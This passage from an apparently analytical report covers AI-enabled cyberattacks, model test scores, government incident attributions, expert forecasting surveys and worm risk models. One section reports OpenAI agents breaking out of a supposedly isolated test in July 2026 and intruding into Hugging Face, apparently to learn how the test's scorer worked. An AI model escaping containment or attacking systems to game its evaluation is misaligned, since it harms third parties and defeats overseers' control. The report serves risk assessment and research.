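Finally, the team picked 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, the security firm now called Irregular, that tested skills needed at the bottlenecks. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, limited to 30 commands per challenge, solved 11 of them, including six of the ten easiest and one of the twelve hardest. It did best at staying hidden (40%) and developing malware (30%), and much worse at gathering information (11%) and exploiting vulnerabilities (6%). Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at that point mainly offered them speed and scale.

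The model's best score was therefore in a skill that adds little to the cost of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues say that staying hidden matters mostly during installation and command and control, which together take less than 10% of the cost. The saving from AI at any one stage is:

saving = stage's share of total cost × fraction of that cost AI removes

A model that halved the cost of weaponisation would cut the attacker's total cost by 18%, compared with about 10% for a model that did all the work of installation and command and control for free. A fall in cost at a bottleneck is therefore a better warning sign than a high score elsewhere. If weaponisation became free, the bottleneck would move to reconnaissance, which would make up about 30% of the remaining cost, and testers would need to give it more attention.

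However, the calculation undervalues stealth. All thirteen attacks are famous because they did serious damage, so the experts estimated the cost of successful attacks and left out the failed attempts along the way. If better concealment doubles the share of attacks that succeed, it halves the expected cost per success, which is a bigger saving than free weaponisation. The estimates also assume that a well-paid professional does the work. A teenager who can't write an exploit is limited by skill, which a cost in dollars doesn't capture well.

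Another gap in the framework is that its published test results are only success rates. To show a fall in cost, the team would have had to time experts on the same challenges with and without the model. The scores are also more out of date than the expert estimates, because they come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is far behind current models.

### Two cases seen from the developer's side

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted an espionage campaign that used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. The company was highly confident that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was responsible. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each intrusion. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and some of the login details the model reported obtaining did not work.

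Anthropic could watch the attackers using its model, which is unusually direct evidence. But outsiders could not verify most of its account, and security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail. The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because a person who chooses the target and decides when to proceed may contribute more than their share of the working time suggests.

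The attackers evidently automated most of the campaign with models roughly as capable as Claude Sonnet 4.5, by dividing the work into short tasks and supervising the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, had a time horizon of only 16 minutes at 80% success in AISI's tests. Forecasts of when AI will carry out whole attacks unaided will therefore overestimate how long it will take to become seriously useful to a skilled group.

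The evidence of AI involvement is stronger still for the intrusion at Hugging Face, because OpenAI ran the agents itself. The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test in which they were supposed to be isolated. In an independent investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and concluded that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scorer worked.

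This case shows that AI agents can compromise a real technology company without a person directing them to. But one case does not show how often criminals could do the same with the models available to them. The case also shows how hard attribution can be. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to the agents on its own systems until 20 July.

### The attacks on governments in late 2026

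The European Commission detected an attack on its systems on 22 October 2026 and took several applications offline. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, later called it "an AI generated cyber campaign" that had misused a publicly available tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). He would not name the tool or the attacker. Politico identified the tool as ARTEX, a framework designed for penetration testing, in which organisations have their own defences attacked to find weaknesses. The Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026) reports that this was the first time the EU had disclosed an attack using an AI tool.

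Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took online services for pensions and benefits offline in late November after a cyberattack. Payments continued, and the department brought in 600 extra staff to answer telephones, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the government was "confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". As evidence he cited "the speed and nature of the activity", according to Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*. This inference is reasonable but weak, since ordinary automated tools are also fast. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) notes that the government has not named the tools or the attackers, and warns against treating its assessment as a completed forensic finding.

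Canada announced a case on the same day. Officials had detected unauthorised activity in government networks over several weeks, and on 25 November the foreign ministry discovered a breach of the online export permit system. Foreign minister Anita Anand said the activity "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). The government did not identify the attackers or say whether they had taken anything, and it did not link the case to the European or British attacks.

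| Attack | Who attributes it to AI | Basis given | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about thirty organisations, 2025 | Anthropic | The attackers' use of its own model | Technical details that outsiders could check |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI and METR | The agents' own activity | Whether criminals could do the same |
| European Commission, October 2026 | The Commission's spokesman | The Commission's investigation | Official names for the tool and the attacker |
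| UK DWP, November 2026 | The prime minister | Speed and nature of the activity | Forensic confirmation |
| Canadian government, November 2026 | The foreign minister and the chief information officer's office | Activity that "appears" to involve AI tools | Evidence for the attribution |

None of the three governments has described anything like the Zero Energy result. The Canadian government says many of the weaknesses were well known and that AI helps attackers find and use them faster. Its cyber agency reports that attackers increasingly use AI-enabled tools to link several stages of an attack and repeat them against many targets.

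In terms of DeepMind's stages, AI seems to have made reconnaissance easier and reduced the human labour needed to run many attacks at once. One China-linked group used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* (2026). There is much less public evidence that attackers have used AI to make weaponisation, the largest bottleneck, easier, although OpenAI's tests of exploit development suggest that its best models could do so.

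### Do tests miss real-world risk?

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), both at the technology company Cisco, argued that AI safety researchers were wrong to treat success on a hacking test as direct evidence of risk. They started from ordinary risk assessment, in which an analyst identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. Testing a model identifies the hazard and helps with part of the frequency estimate.

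The rest of that step depends on whether attackers adopt the technology. They are more likely to do so if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more victims at once, takes little expertise to use and helps them get past defences. The damage then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many people can carry out attacks who couldn't before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main evidence came from phishing. The FBI's complaints centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though language models write fluent emails very cheaply and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free internet domain names. If losing free domains made that much difference, writing the emails was probably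 not what limited phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite an argument by the researcher Cormac Herley that scammers make their messages implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply, in which case better prose might even be a disadvantage to them.

They also gave a precedent from AI research. Researchers spent a decade studying adversarial examples, which are inputs subtly altered to fool an AI system, and one early paper has more than 18,000 citations. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case in which attackers had used the mathematical techniques from this research to cause harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

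Events since then support their account of adoption. Attackers quickly took up attack frameworks, which are cheap, let one person attack many targets, and can be downloaded by anyone. The FBI says misuse of ARTEX began by August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026). Microsoft has since seen groups linked to China and North Korea use it, as reported in Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). None of this required finding zero-days in hardened browsers, the ability that led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical, so a forecaster who watched only that ability would have expected a different kind of attack.

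But phishing was a poor guide to AI agents. An agent takes over the labour of trying one target after another, while a model that writes emails takes over only one small task that required little work. Anyone who concluded from the flat phishing figures that criminals would largely ignore AI was wrong within two years. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had noted that slow adoption could also explain the figures, which would mean an increase later.

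Tests were also more informative than the paper's title suggests. An attack framework is useless without a model that can work through many steps, and narrow cyber tasks and ranges measure that ability. The scores of open-weight models in the summer of 2026 were a fair sign that such frameworks were about to become more useful. The scores couldn't show whether someone would package the ability in a convenient free tool, or when attackers would notice it.

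The paper's framework also begins with a person who wants to misuse a model, so it doesn't cover intrusions like the one at Hugging Face.

### What incident records leave out

An AI-assisted attack reaches the public record only if someone notices the attack, realises that AI was involved and discloses both facts:

reported AI attacks = actual AI attacks × P(noticed) × P(recognised as AI, if noticed) × P(disclosed, if recognised)

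Suppose attackers use AI in 1,000 attacks. Victims notice half of them, investigators recognise the use of AI in a fifth of those, and victims disclose a tenth of the recognised cases, so the public hears of ten. If investigators learn to recognise AI in three fifths of the noticed attacks, the public hears of 30, even though the number of attacks has not changed.

Better recognition may account for part of the rise in autumn 2026. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's institutions, published a warning about ARTEX on 5 November, and the FBI followed on 13 November, so security teams knew better what to look for. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the NCSC dates it from September, before either warning. The public accounts of the NCSC's statement include no counts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from better recognition.

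The cases that people notice are also unrepresentative. Burnham inferred that the attackers of the DWP had used AI because the attack was fast. An intruder who used a model slowly and carefully would not leave that clue, so the records will tend to include fast, noisy attacks and miss the quiet ones that skilled spies prefer. Some fast attacks that officials attributed to AI may instead have relied on conventional software.

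Developers' records can miss attacks that don't use their services. Google can catalogue misuse of its own models, and Anthropic found the espionage campaign because the attackers used its service. If attackers move to open-weight models, which they can run themselves, developers may report less misuse even as the actual amount grows.

Disclosure is also selective. The Commission confirmed its attack four weeks after detecting it, the day Politico broke the story. Some victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, but others have a reason to emphasise AI, since an attack with advanced technology sounds less like negligence. Burnham used the DWP attack to argue for international safeguards on AI. The attributions may still be correct, but these motives and the selective disclosure make a count of announcements a poor measure of the trend. Press coverage adds to the confusion. Help Net Security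 lists recent cyber incidents at a US Treasury agency and at Czech government services alongside the Canadian breach, without reporting any evidence that AI was involved in the US or Czech incidents.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator should change before the harm does, and a lagging indicator records harm that has already happened. The table gives the latest values, using official figures where they exist.

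| Indicator | Type | Latest value | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Leading | GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs | Attackers' access to the model, and human defenders |
| Cost per success | Leading | About $168 for a median run on Zero Energy | The cost of being caught |
| Time from disclosure to exploitation | Leading for losses | "Within days" for many advanced groups, May 2025 | Attacks that don't use newly disclosed flaws |
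| Attack frameworks in use | Leading for losses | 8,105 hosts, a private firm's count | Whether the user is a criminal or a legitimate tester |
| Incident counts | Lagging | 1,831 reports to the NCSC, 80 of them nationally significant, in the year to August 2026 | Unreported attacks, and the part AI played |
| Losses | Lagging | No figure in the three governments' initial statements | Costs that emerge later |

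The value for time to exploitation comes from a UK government report that predicted AI would shorten the interval further by 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Warns Retail Attacks Must Serve as a “Wake-up Call”* (2025). Time to exploitation is in theory one of the most useful indicators, because it measures what attackers do and shows defenders how quickly they must patch. GLM-5.3 can turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits for about $1,000, which is a good reason to expect the interval to shrink.

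Yet the time attackers take to exploit a newly disclosed flaw would probably have given little warning of the attacks in autumn 2026. The NCSC found that the attack frameworks mostly targeted careless configurations and default or leaked passwords, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Attackers can exploit these weaknesses far faster and more often without that time changing. The security firm Infrawatch's count of hosts running attack frameworks comes closer to measuring what changed. But a single count can't show a trend, and some of those hosts must belong to legitimate testers.

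Incident counts are difficult to use even as a record of the past. The NCSC dealt with 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to The Independent's *Prepare to work without IT at all, warns UK cyber chief* (2025). The figure of 80 for the following year, which also appears in techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, would be a fall of more than 60%, but it is hard to reconcile with the rate that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave in April 2026. He said the agency was still handling about four such incidents a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), and at that rate it would reach 80 in 20 weeks.

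In 2025 Horne said that over half of the incidents the NCSC handled were nationally significant, but in 2026 the share was 24%, or 80 of the 337 that needed its support. A change in what the NCSC counts as nationally significant is a more likely explanation than a real fall. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) gives another count from Horne, of more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026. He believed that states were behind about three quarters of them. None of these totals measures how many attackers used AI.

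The NCSC's latest review found that none of the AI use it observed in real attacks had made a new class of attack possible, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). That is useful evidence about the period the review covers, which ended on 31 August 2026, just before the marked rise began. If the agency keeps to its usual schedule, its first annual count to include the attacks of autumn 2026 will appear in late 2027.

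## Surveys of experts and superforecasters

Institutes ask people to estimate probabilities for questions that incident records and model tests can't answer, such as how many people would release a destructive program if AI made one easy to write, or whether a government will block a dangerous model. Incident records cover only what attackers have already done, and tests measure only what a model can do on its own. Institutes usually survey both specialists and superforecasters. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions but may know little about computer security.

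### How a forecasting survey works

A forecasting question needs a clearly described event, a deadline and a source that will settle the answer. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, for example, asked about state-linked attacks that use AI to disrupt critical infrastructure in G20 countries. Its rules excluded attacks by criminals with no demonstrated ties to a state, attempts that defenders blocked, and most disruptions of under two hours. These details can decide the answer. The British government has called the November 2026 attack on its pensions department AI-enabled but has not named the attackers, so the attack would not count under these rules.

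For questions about quantities, forecasters usually assign probabilities to ranges. In another question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, they predicted how many ransomware victims a monthly report would list for August 2025. The total for August 2024 had been 449. The forecasters gave a 5% chance to a total below 450, and the actual total was 450 or more.

A poorly chosen source can make a forecasting question unreliable. *UK Ransomware forecasts* describes a question about whether any AI would solve 30% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, by August 2025. The leading model had solved nine of the 40 tasks, or 22.5%. One forecaster pointed out that three more successes would be enough and could happen by chance. Several noticed that the public leaderboard did not seem to be updated regularly, so a model might pass 30% without the result appearing there.

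Researchers normally report the spread of answers and the median, which one extreme forecast hardly changes. They also ask for written reasons, which can show whether two forecasters actually disagree or read the question differently.

Once the outcome is known, researchers can score the forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. On RAND's infrastructure question the crowd's final forecast was 4%, and the event did not happen. The first line below is the crowd's score, and the second is what it would have scored if the event had happened:

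4% forecast, no qualifying attack: (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016

4% forecast, qualifying attack: (0.04 − 1)² = 0.9216

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and forecasters score best on average by giving the probability they believe. One question is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who said 1% would have beaten the crowd here even if 4% was the wiser answer. To check whether someone's 4% forecasts are sound, researchers need about a hundred of them, and about four should come true.

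Policy institutes often need conditional questions, which ask for a probability on the assumption that something else happens. They ask how likely a disastrous attack is, then how likely it would be if AI gained a certain ability, and treat the difference as the effect of that ability. If the condition never comes true, nobody can score the second answer. Respondents told to assume that AI gains one ability early may also infer that it has improved in other ways, and the difference will then include more than the effect of that ability.

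### GovAI's study of computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) uses conditional questions to estimate how much damage AI could do by helping people create worms, which are malware that spreads from machine to machine by itself. It considers only worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on large numbers of machines. Halstead and Righetti work at GovAI and ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute.

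The main historical cases are two worms from 2017. WannaCry, apparently released by North Korea to raise money, did about $1 billion of damage. It stopped spreading after seven hours because its code included an accidental kill switch. NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and cost about $10 billion. These are the only two data-damaging worms since 2009 that cost at least $1 billion. The historical rate of such worms is therefore about 13% a year, and their average cost is around $1 billion a year.

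Halstead and Righetti estimated that worst-case versions of these worms could have cost about $100 billion. Extending WannaCry's early growth by another 13 hours gives $3.9 trillion, but they rejected that figure because defenders would have disconnected machines by then, and a company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its computers fail. They relied more on scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's, which ranged from $85 billion to $193 billion.

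Both worms used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and both caused damage soon after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked those exploits in April 2017. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main bottleneck is developing what they call elite exploits. These exploits need no action by the victim, let attackers run their own code with high privileges, and work on software used on more than ten million machines.

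Prices also support this. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit. If hobbyists could develop them, there would be so many for sale that the price would collapse. Many low-skilled people launched worms before 2005, when computers were easier to infect, so a lack of willing attackers probably doesn't explain why worms later became rare.

But the leak is also evidence that the exploit isn't the only difficulty. Some hobbyists presumably wanted to cause the same damage, yet none is known to have done so in the months before most users installed the patch. Even North Korea's state hackers released code with many errors. Expert reviewers added that worms without elite exploits might do comparable damage. If they are right, a developer that tests only for elite exploits could recognize the danger too late.

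### Who answered, and what they were told

Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts took part. Two of the experts completed a shorter version of the survey. In the second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters but only four experts replied. Participants received about $700 on average. The experts were people the researchers could easily reach, and some had also commented on drafts of the study.

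All respondents received a 16-page background paper that left out the authors' own estimates to avoid influencing the answers. Unlike participants in a Delphi study, respondents could not discuss their forecasts or revise them after seeing other people's reasons.

The central condition was a hypothetical experiment at the end of 2025 in which access to frontier AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. By default, respondents were to assume that the model was open-weight and had no safeguards. This threshold is much more precise than "significant uplift" because someone could run the experiment, although no one has published such a trial.

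### Capability, willingness and damage

The study divides attackers into five groups and estimates the chance that each is able to launch a worm, the chance that at least one member would want to, and the damage. For each group:

p = P(able) × P(at least one willing)

P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

expected damage = P(at least one attack) × damage per attack

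The extra damage due to AI is the result with the new ability minus the result without further AI progress. The calculation covers only the first major attack in a year, because that attack might prompt better defences or inspire imitators.

The table gives the median answers from the second wave, before any further help from AI.

| Attacker | Can develop elite exploits: experts | Same: superforecasters | At least one willing: experts | Same: superforecasters |
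|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 0% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional | 0% | 0.5% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of ten experienced hackers | 1% | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| State-level team of 100 | 27% | 70% | 57% | 18% |
| State-level team of 1,000 | 94% | 95% | 35% | 5% |

The people most likely to release a worm can't develop the exploits it needs. The states that can develop them have reasons not to release one, such as the risk that it will damage their own country. AI could therefore do the most harm by giving the first group the ability to develop exploits.

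The respondents disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm. Experts gave a 35% chance that at least one of the most capable states would be willing to do so within a year, compared with 5% for the superforecasters and 3% for Halstead and Righetti. Multiplying the medians, including the chance of completing the rest of the work on a worm, gives a rough yearly chance of an attack of 38% for the experts, 26% for the superforecasters and 4% for Halstead and Righetti. Halstead and Righetti instead ran simulations over the full range of each estimate. They report broad agreement on the size of the risk, by which they mean that the damage estimates are usually within a factor of ten of each other.

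Respondents in the first wave also estimated the overall risk directly. The starting probabilities in the first row follow from the increases Halstead and Righetti report.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts, no further AI progress | Experts, with the new ability | Superforecasters, no further AI progress | Superforecasters, with the new ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion | About 12% | 41% | About 5% | 15% |
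| Expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti's risk model gives a smaller increase, of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year from the first major attack. They trust it more than the expected damages in the second row, whose starting values are about ten times what history suggests. Smaller attacks are unlikely to explain the gap, because a few very large attacks should cause most of the damage. Halstead and Righetti deserve credit for discounting one of their own survey's main results, but the problem with that result gives some reason to doubt the respondents' other estimates of rare events.

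### What so small a survey can support

With four experts, the median is halfway between the two middle answers. For example, if the answers were 5%, 10%, 60% and 90%, the median would be 35%. If the third expert said 20% instead of 60%, the median would fall to 15%. One or two people could therefore account for part of the experts' high estimate of states' willingness.

The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. In the second wave, the median expert gave an individual professional a 0% chance of doing the rest of the work on a worm, even if they already had the exploit. Taken literally, this means that giving such people elite exploits would hardly raise the risk, yet experts in the first wave had more than tripled their estimate of it. Half of the experts dropped out between the two waves, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The experts may also have assumed that an AI able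 to develop exploits would help with everything else, which the authors think is likely.

Agreement between the authors and the respondents is weaker evidence than it looks, because the respondents had read the authors' background paper, and the authors moved their own estimates of attackers' abilities towards the survey's answers where the historical evidence was ambiguous. The authors now think it would have been better to share their full reasoning and estimates, to make disagreements easier to understand. That would probably also have pulled the respondents' answers closer to the authors' estimates.

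Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat the numbers as order-of-magnitude guides. They claim only "a prima facie case" that developers should test for the ability to develop elite exploits and consider safeguards if they find it. That conclusion is reasonable even without the experts' answers, because it depends much more on what happened in 2017 than on the survey.

Respondents also compared ways of releasing a model with this ability. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that keeping it closed and training it to refuse harmful requests would reduce the risk, as would giving vetted defenders a four-month head start before open release, but they disagreed about how much. Several respondents doubted that defenders could fix everything in four months. In AISI's tests, open-weight models trailed closed ones by at least four months, so defenders may get about that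 much time regardless of how developers release their models.

### Timing before Claude Mythos

The survey ended in January 2026, when frontier models were good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits for a set of Firefox vulnerabilities twice in several hundred attempts. In April, Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. GovAI published the study in July, and the authors added these results without running the survey again.

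Respondents forecast when AI would give moderately skilled hackers the ability described in the hypothetical experiment. The median forecasts are 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters in the study's summary, but 2032 and 2030 in a later chapter. Halstead and Righetti say these forecasts "now appear conservative". They don't think AI had reached the threshold when they published, partly because Anthropic had not publicly released Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight version without safeguards would reach it.

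That possibility became more realistic in August, when Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.3, which built nearly as many complete exploits as Mythos Preview on a test using browser flaws. The forecast years now look late, but the test doesn't show that they were wrong. A browser exploit normally works only if the victim opens a web page, and the study's definition of an elite exploit excludes exploits that require this. The threshold also concerns what moderately skilled people can do with a model, whereas the test measured the model itself. Only a trial with such people could show whether the threshold has been reached.

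### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger and more regular survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)* describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public, which the institute plans to continue for three years. Repeating the survey lets researchers see when people change their minds.

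The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, is equally likely to come before or after 2035, which implies a chance of roughly a third by 2035.

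Cyberattacks and AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure were among the causes that forecasters mentioned most often. But the question doesn't measure cyber risk separately, and its $100 billion threshold excludes most serious cyberattacks. WannaCry and NotPetya, for example, both caused far less damage than that.

The wave's main cyber question was about losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI. These losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Experts forecast losses for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and for one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at intellectual and physical work. For comparison, the last column shows what losses would be if they kept doubling about every three years, as they did between 2022 and 2025.

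| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Recent growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

Even in the rapid-progress scenario, the median forecast for losses in 2031 is below the simple trend. Experts expected losses to grow by about 12% a year after 2028, less than half the recent rate, even though AI would be overtaking the best humans at that point. They may have expected defenders to benefit more by then, or fraud to run into other limits. They may also have found it hard to name a number so far above any total they had seen. However, they gave a one-in-four chance of losses of at least $93 billion.

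The respondents' reasons were mostly about deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, so their forecasts are of limited use for predicting break-ins. The forecasts also rest partly on an argument that has failed before, since reported phishing did not clearly rise in the first year after ChatGPT. The FBI's figure for 2026 will provide an early check, but it won't show how much of any increase was due to AI.

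### Even odds of a government restricting a release

Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the US, the UK or the EU would block or limit a new AI system's first public release for safety reasons. The experts' median forecast was a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034. Forecasters who expected this early pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos and to EU AI Act enforcement powers due to take effect in August 2026. Others argued that governments usually regulate how products are used, and that developers' voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary.

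Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. That fits the wording of the question, but the distinction would hardly matter to a foreign company that had just lost access. The 50% forecast therefore applies to a much narrower question than the chance of "government restrictions on AI".

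OpenAI's own limits on access to GPT-6 Astra later gave the sceptics some support by making government intervention less necessary.

### A check against METR's measurements

Most of these questions will take years to resolve, but one from the institute's previous wave, in April and May 2026, already allows a partial check. Forecasters predicted METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks at the end of 2026, and the group medians were 3.4 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, METR's figure for one model was already 3 hours and 6 minutes.

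The medians implied growth of only 10% to 13% over the rest of the year. At a doubling time of four months, which AISI found by fitting METR's recent results, the horizon would reach about 12 hours by the end of December. Some respondents probably answered before 8 May and didn't know the new figure. Still, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month earlier, and just extending the existing trend would have given a much higher number.

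The question does not resolve until the year ends. Its final score will depend on whether METR can measure the newest models, because its longest tasks may be too easy for them. If METR publishes no later figure, the medians could look accurate even if models had far exceeded them.

### Scenarios with dates

Another way to forecast is to write a detailed story of what might happen. AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025, has China steal the weights of a leading American model in February 2027. A story like this connects events that surveys treat separately. The theft, for example, changes who can use the model and how the American and Chinese governments behave.

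Adding detail to a scenario makes it more persuasive but less likely. If a scenario depends on five events, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a 33% chance. Readers can grade it fairly only by checking each dated claim separately and recording how early or late it was. This is easier if the forecasters give each claim a probability in advance.

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) was drafted mainly by language models and checked by human researchers. It recommends using forecasts much as military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for an unlikely invasion if it would be serious enough. The report also recommends naming in advance the observations that should trigger a change of plan. For a hospital, such a trigger might be the first open-weight model to break into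 AISI's hardened Zero Energy network. The hospital could then prepare without predicting when that will happen.

### Biases, and the case for panels

The wording of a question can matter as much as what the respondents know. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift forecasts of human-level AI by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. The first report from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel had a similar problem, according to comments under *Introducing LEAP*. The institute had asked members to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, but presented their answers as if they were direct probabilities of that progress. It corrected the report after a reader objected.

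Survey results also depend on who responds. People who agree to spend hours on a survey about AI and cyberattacks may worry about the subject more than their colleagues do, and the most knowledgeable attackers work in intelligence agencies and often can't take part. Superforecasters are less likely to have a professional stake in the answer, but they earned their reputations mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved fairly soon. That experience may not help them much in estimating the chance of a worm that causes $10 billion in damage.

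Respondents may also anchor on numbers they have just read, such as last year's FBI total or the cost of NotPetya. Leaving out the authors' estimates removes one anchor, but respondents still need a starting point. A survey on a new subject can avoid anchoring only by giving people almost no information, which would make their answers worse.

Slow updating is the bias with the clearest evidence in cyber forecasting. The METR forecasts allowed for almost no growth, and the expected dates for elite exploits soon looked late. Publication delays make this worse. The first wave of the worm survey was nearly a year old when the study came out, and at a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would have grown almost sixfold in a year. Sarma and colleagues also note that few questions about advanced AI have resolved, so forecasters have little chance to learn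 how wrong they tend to be.

These weaknesses are good reasons to prefer test results where tests exist. A panel shouldn't overrule a measured trend in what models can do unless its members can explain why the trend will change. But no test can show whether North Korea would release another worm, and the historical record contains only one comparable decision. Specialists in the worm survey disagreed about this far more than about whether the most capable states can develop the exploits. An institute with money for one more study would learn more from examining states' motives than from asking another dozen people about states' abilities.

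Institutes could also add short-term questions to each long-term survey to learn how far to trust the panel. If GovAI repeats its study, it could ask the same people to predict the best open-weight score on ExploitBench six months later, giving a probability for each range of scores. Anyone whose forecast turned out far too low would have good reason to reconsider their date for elite exploits, and readers could take that record into account without waiting until 2031.

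## Risk models that turn capability into expected harm

GovAI's worm survey combined separate estimates of attackers' ability, their willingness and the damage they would do into an expected yearly loss. SaferAI has built similar models for nine other types of attack, from invoice fraud to espionage, and has tried to link the losses to benchmark scores. If the link were reliable, a developer could test a new AI model and estimate how much damage attackers would do with it each year.

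### Why set a threshold by harm

Aviation already has risk thresholds. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such limits on risk with AI developers' capability thresholds, which limit only a source of risk.

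Researchers at SaferAI argue that a developer that never measures risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce that risk, or whether they are enough. Testing one ability at a time can also miss combinations. A model that is fairly good at both studying targets and writing malware may be more dangerous than you would expect from either score alone. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, add that the same capability can be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another, depending on the safeguards and on what attackers are doing.

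SaferAI wants to make statements such as "if a model scores above X on this benchmark, we are 90% confident that the expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion". Expected damage is the average damage across everything that might happen in a year, weighted by probability. A regulator could compare that figure with a legal limit. To convert a test score into this figure, SaferAI also has to estimate how attackers would behave and what their attacks would cost.

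### Four factors and a baseline

Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They first combined types of attacker, target and attack, then kept nine combinations that were realistic, distinct and historically common, and where they expected AI to help the attacker. They graded attackers on a five-level scale from RAND. Level 1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, level 3 is about ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million, and level 5 is the top cyber unit of a leading state.

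Each of the nine models has the same four factors:

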